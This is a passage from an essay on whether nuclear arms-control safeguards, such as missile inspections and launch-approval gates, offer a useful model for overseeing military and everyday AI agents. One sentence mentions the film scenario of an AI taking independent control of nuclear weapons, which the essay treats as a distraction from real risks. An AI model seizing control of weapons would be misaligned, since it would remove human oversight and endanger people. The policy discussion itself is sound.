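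Physical differences also limit which safeguards carry over, because nuclear material requires large facilities, while a model is a file. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless, so AI inspections would not work like missile inspections.

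Fujimoto and Benz still use the nuclear analogy, for three reasons. They consider the risks of military AI comparable in scale to those of nuclear weapons, they regard nuclear arms control as the fullest record of hostile superpowers building trust and checking compliance, and they note that AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The last reason makes the analogy convenient but doesn't show that it is accurate. They acknowledge that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties also offer useful lessons, but leave them out to keep the argument cohesive.

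War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons, as in the *Terminator* films, does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. Dramatic comparisons like this one may leave too little attention for AI used in warning and advice.

The best argument for borrowing from nuclear safeguards is that the problem has the same structure even when the stakes are different. Torges makes this claim about military AI, where a few people or machines may control a great deal of force, and much of it also applies to a hospital or a bank. A stricter gate blocks more good actions unless the evidence improves, and an order with a valid code can still be unwise. Both points follow from how gates work, so they would hold even if the worst outcome were a few hours of lost work. How strict a gate should be does depend on the stakes, so it would be a mistake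 to use a nuclear threshold in an office.

Banks and hospitals are examples of the same structure and have far better data, since they see thousands of errors a year. For everyday agents, fraud checks are probably a better guide than missile launches to how often an agent should ask for approval. They are less useful for an AI system whose worst failure would be catastrophic and has never happened, because its owners would have no such errors to count. Nuclear states have worked under that condition for decades. They have also faced the question of whether to put a check on the person at the top for longer, and have mostly chosen not to.
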